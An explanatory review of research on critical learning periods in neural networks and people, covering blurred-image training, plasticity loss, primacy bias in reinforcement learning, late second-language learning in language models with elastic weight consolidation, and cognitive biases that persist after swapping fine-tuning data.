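In one experiment, researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10, starting with blurred pictures. They shrank each 32 × 32 picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a set number of epochs, which varied between runs, they switched to clear images and trained for 160 more epochs, as long as they trained a comparison network that saw only clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network did much worse than the comparison network,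 with up to three times as many errors.

A second experiment kept the blurred phase at 40 epochs and varied when it started. The blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later. The harm rises and then falls as the starting point moves later, much as it does with age in kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days.

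In control experiments, turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels during the early epochs caused no lasting harm. Neither change removes fine detail from the images, and people can also adapt to an upside-down view as adults. Replacing the images with white noise did some harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that noise contains no information about real images, while blurred images train the network as if fine detail did not exist. The network's first layer supports this explanation. After a long blurred phase it contained only smooth patterns, and training on clear images did not add the sharp ones that a normal network learns.

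The effect also appeared in a ResNet, in a network without convolutions trained to recognize handwritten digits, and in training with the Adam optimizer. It was larger in networks with more layers. It also appeared when the learning rate was held constant, so Achille and colleagues concluded that their usual practice of lowering the rate during training was not the cause.

### Fisher information

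Achille and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the critical period in *Fisher information*, a measure of how strongly a network's outputs depend on its weights. For an image x, a network with weights w gives each label y a probability p(y|x). The total they tracked is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖².

To calculate it, researchers draw a label for an image at random, using the network's own probabilities. They find how steeply the logarithm of that label's probability changes with each weight, then add up the squares of these slopes. They average this sum over many images and draws. When the average is near zero, small changes to the weights barely affect the outputs.

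This number rose steeply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. The network's sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. The density of connections in a macaque's visual cortex also rises early in life, then declines as the brain prunes them.

The distribution across layers also changed. A network trained on clear images relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images relied on its top layers. The network could shift back towards the middle layers if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if it ended late. Achille and colleagues call this early flexibility *information plasticity*.

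The match between the two curves is a correlation, obtained by fitting a formula with three adjustable numbers. Fisher information can also fall without any loss of the ability to learn. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which drops from 0.25 at w = 0 to about 0.018 at w = 4 because the network has become more confident. Yet an example with the opposite label would push the weight almost twice as hard at w = 4 as at w = 0. The fall in Fisher information may therefore accompany the end of the critical period without causing it.

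### A race between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for critical periods in a much simpler system, a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices in succession. It has no neurons that can become inactive, and researchers can write down the equations that govern its learning.

Their first model has two pathways, a and b, which receive the same input and add their outputs together, rather like two eyes. The equations separate into one race for each feature of the data. To simplify further, let every weight in pathway a be u and every weight in pathway b be v, give both pathways D layers, and set the target output to 1. Then the weights grow at these rates:

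- pathway a: u^(D−1) × (1 − u^D − v^D)
- pathway b: v^(D−1) × (1 − u^D − v^D)

The bracket is the part of the target that the two pathways have not yet learned. With two or more layers, the factor in front of it makes the larger weight grow faster. Start both weights at 0.1, freeze b until u has reached 0.5, and then let both learn until the bracket is zero. Without the freeze, each pathway would end up supplying half of the output. With it, the share of pathway b depends heavily on depth:

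| Layers in each pathway | Final share of pathway b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.14% |

Freezing b after both pathways have finished learning makes no difference, because the bracketed term is already zero. A critical period therefore arises without any change in the learning rule or the step size.

Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a full network with four layers in each pathway. Blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature. A block from epoch 400 to 550 affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and one from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect.

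Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a classic experiment by R. W. Guillery, who closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small area of the retina in the other. The closed eye later took over vision only in the region that the damaged area would have served. In the model, a pathway they had blocked early learned only the one feature they had removed from the competing pathway.

However, the two pathways together always learned the same overall task, so the early block changed only which pathway learned it. To study lasting harm to performance, Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in the gaps in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known entries. The *rank* of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Networks that first trained for a long time on a table of rank 10 were worse at completing a table of rank 5, and the harm was greater in deeper networks. Starting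 with a table of rank 2 did no harm, and the effect disappeared with 3,000 or more known entries. In this model, early training has a lasting effect only when the later data are too sparse to determine the answer.

### Larger steps repair most of the damage

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the effects of early blur. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the drop in accuracy and removed nearly all of it by resetting the step size to its initial value when the blur ended. The larger the new step size, the better the network recovered.

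This could matter so much in the original recipe because the step size started at 0.05 and shrank by 3 per cent in every epoch, including the blurred ones. After 100 epochs of blur it was about 0.0024. Das and colleagues measure the amount of plain SGD training by adding up the squared step sizes. By that measure, the 160 clear epochs that followed provided about 1/440 as much training as 160 epochs from the start of the schedule.

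The control with a constant step size shows that a critical period can occur without shrinking steps. But that step size was 0.001, which the usual schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs, so the control does not show whether a critical period would occur with large steps throughout.

Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 clear images before giving them the full collection. This *warm start* lowered their final accuracy as well, but resetting the step size removed the gap. Resetting helped less when only some classes of image had been corrupted. The network later confused those classes with others, but its overall accuracy remained high, so an average score could easily hide the damage.

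Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, give a related account. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the weights. For gradient descent, the *effective* step size is the nominal step size divided by the squared length of the weight vector, so it falls as the weights grow even if the nominal step size stays constant. When Lyle and colleagues kept the weights from growing and raised the step size again, networks first trained on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 all reached the same final accuracy.

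Early blur is not always harmful. Human infants are born with immature, low-detail vision, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes how this may help the brain combine information over larger areas and form robust representations of objects. The blur in Achille and colleagues' experiment was harmful because it lasted through most of the network's fast learning.

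### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program (the *agent*) chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its network to earn more of them. Its actions also determine what data it learns from, so a bad start can damage both the network and the data it collects later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that agents tend to *overfit* their first experiences, matching them so closely that later learning suffers. They named this *primacy bias* after the human tendency to generalise from the first facts in a series and pay less attention to later ones.

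In an extreme test, an agent was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 data points and updated its network on them 100,000 times. Normal training then resumed, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates after every action performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experiences to a fresh network, which soon approached the best possible performance. The original network could no longer learn from data that were good enough for a network without its history, which closely fits the definition of lock-in.

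Standard training methods make the problem worse. Many agents keep their experiences in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so older experiences have had more chances to be sampled. If an agent draws one sample per step for a million steps, it draws an experience from step 1,000 about seven times on average and one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

The remedy was to give the last few layers, or all layers in small networks, new random weights at intervals while keeping the buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, resets raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656, and they more than doubled its score when it made 32 updates per action. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. Resets worked even when the new weights came from the same seed as the old ones, so unlucky starting weights were not the cause of the problem.

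*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resets do not stop an agent from sampling old experiences more often, and that very frequent resets can make primacy bias worse. It adds a rule that makes the agent less likely to sample old experiences. Lyle and colleagues found that repeatedly raising the step size helped in some Atari games but made learning unstable in others. Limiting the increases to early training gave more consistent gains.

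The human comparison is much less developed than the engineering. These experiments show what happens when a program trains repeatedly on its earliest data, but they did not test whether people's first impressions persist for the same reason.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning even when nothing was wrong with its early data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and in some cases worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

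The same thing happened when a network learned 100 image classes, five at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. A simulated ant-like robot fared worst. Even on an unchanging floor, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt to walk.

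Many neurons had become inactive during training, and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues' solution, *continual backpropagation*, resets a few of the least-used neurons by giving them new random weights. In a layer of 512 neurons, it reset about one every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment.

In that experiment, the order in which the classes arrived did not affect how accurately the network recognised each one. The loss of plasticity depended on the amount of earlier training. It is therefore a different kind of history dependence from a critical period, where faulty early data leave a particular trace. The two effects also cannot have exactly the same cause, because linear networks do not lose plasticity, according to *FIRE* (2026), but Kleinman and colleagues' deep linear networks do have critical periods.

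Sudden task changes also exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that it is much less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

### Early experience in language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports experiments on language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its predictions improved.

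Practice on other languages helped most models at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest slowed after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights slowed after the seventh. The changes were small, usually a few per cent at most. The three smallest models also slowed when all eight languages were mixed together from the beginning, so the slowdown did not require abrupt changes of language. Larger weights, inactive neurons and abnormal attention patterns often accompanied the decline, but none of them consistently predicted it.

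The onset was later in larger models, in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delayed it by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolation puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The first figure roughly agrees with earlier findings that one-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but both model sizes are well beyond those that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested.

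Pretraining can act as an early experience that limits what comes later. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, a common way to improve models at mathematics. The researchers found that this training barely changed the models' internal representations, whereas fine-tuning on worked examples changed them much more. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came on problems that the models could already often solve.

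Extra training could sometimes get past this limit. Nguyen and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each problem in a set of olympiad questions. Before the extra training, it solved 68.8 per cent of them at least once. Training on easy problems lowered this to 66.4 per cent, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9 per cent. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more of the problems the original had failed to solve, but it began to forget easier ones.

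### Reopening the window in adult animals

Achille and colleagues suggest that critical periods in animals and networks may both arise from how learning systems process information. The sensitivity curves are their most striking evidence, but many processes could produce a similar curve, because any learner that changes quickly at first and slowly later is likely to be most vulnerable near the beginning. They also had to compare blurring all of a network's input with closing only one of a kitten's eyes, because there were too few data on animals with cataracts.

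Rearing animals in darkness lengthens the critical period and does less harm than distorted vision, much as noise did less harm than blur in the network. The parallel is inexact, though. According to Fong and colleagues, a closed eyelid replaces patterned signals with random activity, and this activity weakens the eye's connections. Silencing the eye completely with a drug does not weaken them in the same way.

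Experimenters have reopened the window in adult animals in several ways, as should be possible if chemistry controls it. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* reports that a period of darkness works in mice as old as 535 days, and traces the effect to MMP-9, an enzyme that becomes active around the connections between neurons when the light returns. Other treatments in rodents reduce *inhibition*, the signals with which some neurons quieten others. *Environmental Enrichment Promotes Plasticity and Visual Acuity Recovery* reports that adult amblyopic rats regained their sight when housed in more stimulating surroundings.

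Such results do not always carry over to people. Fong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that none of four drugs tested for this purpose had shown a meaningful benefit in patients. However, *Acceleration of spontaneous visual recovery by voluntary physical exercise* (2024) cites behavioural and drug treatments that worked in both animals and patients.

Fong and colleagues used a nerve toxin to briefly silence the stronger eye. They closed one eye of young mice for three weeks, until about two weeks after the critical period ended, and then injected the toxin into the other eye. The cortex's responses to the weaker eye rose to normal levels and stayed there for weeks after the toxin wore off. Sewing the stronger eye shut for a week, which is closer to patching, produced only a temporary improvement. In four cats, 8 to 10 days of silencing restored balanced responses to the two eyes. The shrunken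 relay cells had also returned to normal size in the three cats whose brains the team examined.

The two-pathway example gives a similar result. With two layers, an early freeze leaves pathway b with 3.8 per cent of the output. If we then silence pathway a, the output again falls far short of the target, and b learns until it can supply all of it. When we restore a, the combined output is too large, so both pathways shrink in proportion and settle at about 49 and 51 per cent. Competition is therefore enough, in principle, to produce a lasting recovery without a chemical switch. The example does not explain why patching works in the young and fails later, because nothing in the equations changes with age.

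Function can also recover when the underlying structure does not. In amblyopic cats, darkness restored the visual cortex's responses but not the shape of the nerve fibres that carry signals to it, as the full title of *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* indicates. Similarly, the networks that learned digits in opposite orders reached the same accuracy but had different internal representations.

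The experiments suggest that neither brain chemistry nor prior learning is the only cause of critical periods in animals. Darkness lengthens the critical period, whereas a purely chemical clock would run at the same speed whatever the animal saw. In rodents, changing the level of inhibition reopens the critical period, which should not happen if only the information already learned mattered. The network experiments show that a learner can have a critical period without brain chemistry, but not that an animal's critical period arises in the same way.

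The two causes may also be connected. Experience could trigger the chemical changes, which might then limit how far later experience can alter the brain, somewhat as a small step size does in a network. Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain may prune its connections because it has already lost information plasticity, rather than losing plasticity because of the pruning. To test this, researchers would have to follow both changes in the same animals and see which came first.

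## Learning a second language late, in people and language models

People may also have a critical period for language. Researchers can use text and speech models to test whether learning alone would produce one, because they can control exactly when a model is first trained on each language.

### The effects of age in people

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early, and most adult learners keep a foreign accent. In 1989, Johnson and Newport found that Korean and Chinese immigrants who arrived in the United States at a later age were worse at judging whether English sentences were grammatical. Researchers disagree about how ability declines with starting age. *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes* (2025) describes a sharp drop after adolescence, while *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period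 Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) describes a gradual decline.

Age also affects whether people forget a first language they have stopped hearing. Adults who emigrate rarely lose theirs completely, but children can. In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested adults born in Korea and raised by French adoptive families. According to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language, it may not be lost*, they were adopted between the ages of three and nine. They did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to the language, and their brain scans showed no specific response to it.

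### Innate and experiential explanations

*Innate* accounts attribute these effects to how the brain matures. Some hold that children have a specialised ability to acquire language, which later fades. Others point to general changes, such as the pruning of unused connections between neurons, which peaks in late childhood and adolescence.

*Experiential* accounts hold that learning a first language itself makes the system harder to change. Pallier (2017) suggests that the brain may stay plastic, but that active use of the first language prevents perfect learning of the second. If so, adoptees who have lost their first language should have an advantage over other late learners. Hyltenstam and colleagues found no such advantage among adoptees in Sweden (*Dominant-language replacement*, 2009). Severe loss of the first language did not improve the second, and the results varied with age, so they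 preferred a maturational explanation.

*Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity* (Ellis and Lambon Ralph, 2000) showed how an experiential account could work. Adults recognise and produce words faster if they learned them early in life. Ellis and Lambon Ralph reproduced this advantage in small neural networks by training them first on one set of patterns, then on that set plus a second.

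The explanation depends on the type of artificial neuron, or *unit*. A common type adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x, and outputs

a = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When gradient descent updates the weights leading into a unit inside the network, it multiplies the error signal by a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output. With small random weights, a is close to 0.5 and this factor is about 0.25. Training pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1. At an output of 0.99, the unit is *saturated*, meaning that the factor is about 0.01 and the same error signal changes the weights about 25 times less. Words that arrive late have to use units that the early words have already saturated, and the network does not learn to tell the late words apart as well, an effect called *entrenchment*.

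The early words keep their advantage only if training on them continues. Otherwise, the later words overwrite them.

### Training models on two languages

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether entrenchment occurs in more modern networks. They used two Transformers: GPT-2, with 137 million weights, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, which fills in missing ones. The training text came from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, with about 600 million tokens per language. In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English. There were four basic schedules:

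- *Monolingual:* the model trains only on English, using two collections of text so that the total amount matches the bilingual schedules.
- *Interleaved:* batches of the two languages alternate from the beginning, as for a child who grows up bilingual.
- *Sequential:* the model trains for six epochs on the first language and then six on the second, like an emigrant who loses all contact with the first.
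- *Sequential-interleaved:* after six epochs on the first language, the model trains on both, like an emigrant who still uses the first.

The interleaved and sequential schedules give the same exposure to each language and differ only in timing. If models learned languages as people do, those trained on the interleaved schedule would be better at English than those trained on the sequential one.

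The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right, and people agree with the official answers 89 per cent of the time. A second experiment reversed the order of the languages to measure how much English the models forgot. Before the switch to German or Finnish, GPT-2 scored 75.1 per cent and RoBERTa 68.8 per cent. The table shows English scores at the end of training, including scores for a fifth schedule that deliberately reduces plasticity.

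| Schedule | GPT-2, English second | RoBERTa, English second | GPT-2, English first | RoBERTa, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 75.7 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 70.7 |
| Interleaved | 74.4 | 66.1 | 74.8 | 67.8 |
| Sequential | 74.7 | 69.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sequential-interleaved | 73.6 | 69.7 | 75.0 | 69.9 |
| Sequential, reduced plasticity | 66.7 | 62.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 |

Starting English late did not hurt the models' scores. GPT-2 scored about the same after sequential and interleaved training, and RoBERTa scored three points higher after sequential training. The two schedules ranked in the same order on a set of language-comprehension tasks.

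Unlike adult emigrants, the models also forgot their first language. On the sequential schedule, their English scores fell almost to chance. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, which happens because gradient descent reduces the loss only on the current data and can change weights that performance on earlier data depends on. Continuing to train on English prevented the forgetting entirely.

The sequential-interleaved schedule is the closest to Ellis and Lambon Ralph's experiment, because it keeps the early material in the training data. It is also relevant to Pallier's idea that using the first language interferes with the second. Continuing to train on the first language, rather than dropping it, lowered GPT-2's English score by about one point but raised RoBERTa's by about half a point, so the results don't consistently support interference.

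### Adding a critical period with elastic weight consolidation

For the fifth schedule, Constantinescu and colleagues reduced the models' plasticity when the second language began. They used *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues had introduced in 2017 to limit catastrophic forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights in proportion to how much they mattered for the earlier task. The loss becomes

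total loss = second-language loss + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training. Fᵢ is the Fisher information for that weight alone on first-language text, whereas Achille and colleagues tracked the total over all weights. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The effect is easy to see with one weight. Suppose the first language left it at 1, the second-language loss is (w + 1)², and k stands for λF. The total loss is then

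(w + 1)² + k(w − 1)²,

which is lowest at w = (k − 1)/(k + 1). With no penalty, the weight moves all the way to −1 and the first language is overwritten. With k = 1 it stops at 0, and with k = 9 it stops at 0.8. A weight that was unimportant for the first language has a k close to zero, so it can still change freely.

Training GPT-2 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) produced both human-like effects. When English was its first language, the model kept most of it, scoring 71.7 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent without EWC. When English was its second language, the model learned it less well, scoring 66.7 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent without EWC.

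The two effects unsurprisingly appeared together, because the penalty protects the old weights and so limits how much training on the new language can change them. Constantinescu and colleagues also chose λ so that the models would end up about equally good at both languages. A much larger λ preserved the first language fully but almost prevented the models from learning the second. The experiment therefore shows that a single loss of plasticity could explain both human findings, but it doesn't show that the effects are the same size in people.

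In the one-weight example, EWC's penalty moves the lowest point of the loss, so training for longer doesn't bring the weight any closer to −1. Constantinescu and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-2, whose second-language score with EWC stayed at about 66 per cent when they extended training from 6 to 48 epochs per language. By contrast, a brain that only learned more slowly with age would catch up, given enough practice.

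The right strength of the penalty varies between models. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, applied EWC to a two-layer GPT-2 with 7 million parameters, using the λ of 20 that Constantinescu and colleagues had used for GPT-2. The penalty reduced the weighted movement of the parameters by only about 6 per cent and barely changed the internal representations in the Transformer layers. The experiment was preliminary, with one run per condition and fewer than 2,500 training sentences per language.

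### What the models can tell us about people

Constantinescu and colleagues tested two strong claims about critical periods. The strong experiential claim is that any successful statistical learner must develop one. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and the language models appear to be one. The strong innate claim is that critical periods require innate constraints. The models are consistent with this claim but are only weak evidence for it, because other learners, possibly including people, might develop a critical period through experience alone. Constantinescu and colleagues think that human critical periods probably have both innate and experiential causes.

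Whether the models count as successful learners is debatable. GPT-2 scored about 75 per cent on BLiMP, well below the human score of 89, and arguably entrenchment sets in only once a learner has fully mastered its first language.

The step size is a more serious problem. Constantinescu and colleagues lowered it during first-language training but reset it when the second language began, as is usual in fine-tuning. In Pawlak's experiments, the same kind of reset removed most of the lasting damage from blurred images. The reset may therefore have restored some of the language models' plasticity.

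The results also need not conflict with the experiments on blurred images. Blur removes fine detail that the network later needs, while German text still requires a model to keep track of grammar and meaning across a sentence. Learning German before English may be more like training on upside-down images, which did no lasting harm. The lack of any early language would be a closer human parallel to blur. Deaf people who first encounter American Sign Language late do worse on some grammatical tasks than those who learn it from birth or early childhood. Constantinescu and colleagues did not try to simulate this, because a model would first have to train on something other than language.

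### Results from other models

Most later experiments have also failed to find a human-like critical period. *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model* (Muller, Li Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on individual grammatical rules from earlier studies of people, in case an overall score had hidden an effect. The pattern of learning varied between rules but mostly did not resemble the human one.

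Koga and colleagues trained HuBERT, a speech model, on recordings of adults talking to young children. They trained each model on a first language for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on a second language for 120,000 steps. They tested whether the models could tell apart similar sounds, such as "dig" and "dog". Switching later left second-language accuracy unchanged or improved it. More first-language training also led the models to forget more of that language, the reverse of the human pattern. However, early training in another language did reduce second-language accuracy, since even the models that switched earliest were less accurate than models trained only on the second language.

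In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 15 different first languages and introduced English at different points. Models that started English later were less proficient in it, and interference from dissimilar first languages persisted. But the later starters also trained on less English text in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of less practice. Constantinescu and colleagues, who kept the amount of English equal, found no clear relation between grammar scores and the first language's similarity to English, except perhaps with EWC.

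### Traces of a forgotten language

A model can fail tests of its first language and still retain something from it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated international adoption by training speech-recognition models on one language and then only on another. In the main example, a model switched from German to French, and within 4,000 updates its German accuracy had fallen to 25.9 per cent, about what it would have scored with scrambled audio. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French.

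When Plantinga and colleagues reintroduced German, the model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14 per cent fewer steps than models that had known only French. It also needed 13 per cent fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so the advantage came specifically from German. The remaining traces of German were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. Replacing those layers with ones from a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing higher layers did.

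Adoptees show a similar effect. Scientific American reports that Korean-born adults adopted by Dutch families before the age of six learned to distinguish and pronounce Korean sounds better than other Dutch adults, although none could speak Korean. The adoptees Pallier and colleagues tested may therefore have kept traces of Korean that the tests did not detect.

Plantinga and colleagues conclude that early experience can have lasting effects without a planned loss of plasticity, since the step size in their experiment never declined. They suggest that low-level representations persist because higher levels depend on them. The experiment is good evidence of path dependence, but not of the two age effects in people, because the models learned the second language fully and lost the use of the first. The models also switched languages early, after at most 8,400 updates, so the experiment provides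 little evidence about late learners.

### Model size and training length

Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the older networks became entrenched because they were so small, while modern models have enough spare capacity to learn a second language easily. The type of unit may also matter, because Ellis and Lambon Ralph's explanation depends on units that level off at high values, and GPT-2's units do not.

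Longer training on the first language might make a late start harmful. With 48 epochs per language, GPT-2 scored 75.8 per cent in English on the sequential schedule and 75.1 on the interleaved one, so a much later start still did no harm, although each schedule was run only once. But that is only about 29 billion tokens of first-language training, including repeats. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' model with 83 million weights did not become slower at learning Vietnamese until it had trained on about 280 billion tokens. Under their scaling rule, larger models slow down later, and a model of GPT-2's size would start to slow down at roughly 350 billion.

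Constantinescu and colleagues may therefore have stopped training well before their models would have lost plasticity. Even after that point, the effect might be small, and a model that learns more slowly might still reach the same final level. A better test would start the second language only after several hundred billion tokens of the first, without resetting the step size, and give early and late learners the same amount of second-language text.

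## Cognitive biases that survive a change of fine-tuning data

Later training can erase almost all of a model's first language, but some cognitive biases seem to last longer. Language models show versions of several biases that psychologists first described in people. In the *framing effect*, a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. In *anchoring*, an unrelated number shifts the model's estimate. In *belief bias*, the model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

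Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, and between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the answers were consistent with the bias being tested. Neither study shows when in training the biases arise. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found stronger biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in the pretrained models they came from, but did not settle whether fine-tuning creates biases or brings out biases already present after pretraining.

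### How to score a bias

Malberg and colleagues test a model by comparing its answers to two versions of the same question. In one anchoring test, the model plays a quality assurance manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The *control* version is the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The *treatment* version adds a question before it, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. Both versions have the same answer options, from 0 to 100 per cent.

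If a₁ is the control answer and a₂ the treatment answer, the score in its simplified form is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂).

The number k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. In the anchoring test, k is −1. A model that chooses 50 per cent without the anchor and 60 per cent with it scores −1 × (50 − 60)/60, or about 0.17. A score near zero means the extra sentence made no consistent difference, and a negative score means it shifted the answers in the opposite direction.

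The benchmark has 1,000 such tests per bias, made up of 200 management scenarios with five variations each. With that many tests, a score between −0.088 and 0.088 could easily be noise. The threshold is 1.96 × √(2/1000), on the cautious assumption that individual scores vary as widely as possible.

A positive score does not show why the answer moved. A person asked about 74 per cent might reasonably take the number as a hint about what is usual, and a model could be following the same conversational convention.

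### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, a method they call *cross-tuning*. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the training data and recipes for both are public. OLMo's fine-tuning dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks, and each example is a single instruction and answer.

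The exchange was informative because the developers' own fine-tuning had moved the two models in opposite directions on some biases. The *certainty effect* in the table is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
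| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

If the fine-tuning data caused the differences in the first two rows, OLMo should resemble T5 after training on Flan, and T5 should resemble OLMo after training on Tulu-2. If pretraining caused them, each model should keep its own tendency whichever dataset it is fine-tuned on.

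Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset with three seeds, producing twelve models. They tested each for 32 biases, the 30 from Malberg's benchmark plus the certainty effect and belief bias. To save computing time, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

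Belief bias on valid arguments gave the clearest result. All six OLMo models had negative scores, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 models had positive ones, from 0.06 to 0.11. The certainty effect was less consistent. T5 averaged 0.12 when fine-tuned on its own data and 0.07 on OLMo's. OLMo averaged −0.07 on T5's data and zero on its own, where its three seeds scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16.

Such spreads were common. When OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, its score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27 depending on the seed, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 45 or 46 per cent. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 across the four combinations of model and data, about as large as the noise threshold. Many of the bias scores are no larger than this, though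 Itzhak and colleagues call the variability moderate. A bias score from a single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence about the model.

### How the models group

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which labels put similar models together. One of their measures is the *silhouette score*. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group. Its silhouette is

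(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 when the labels make no difference. *K-means*, a standard algorithm that finds groups from the scores alone, provided a comparison.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
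| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

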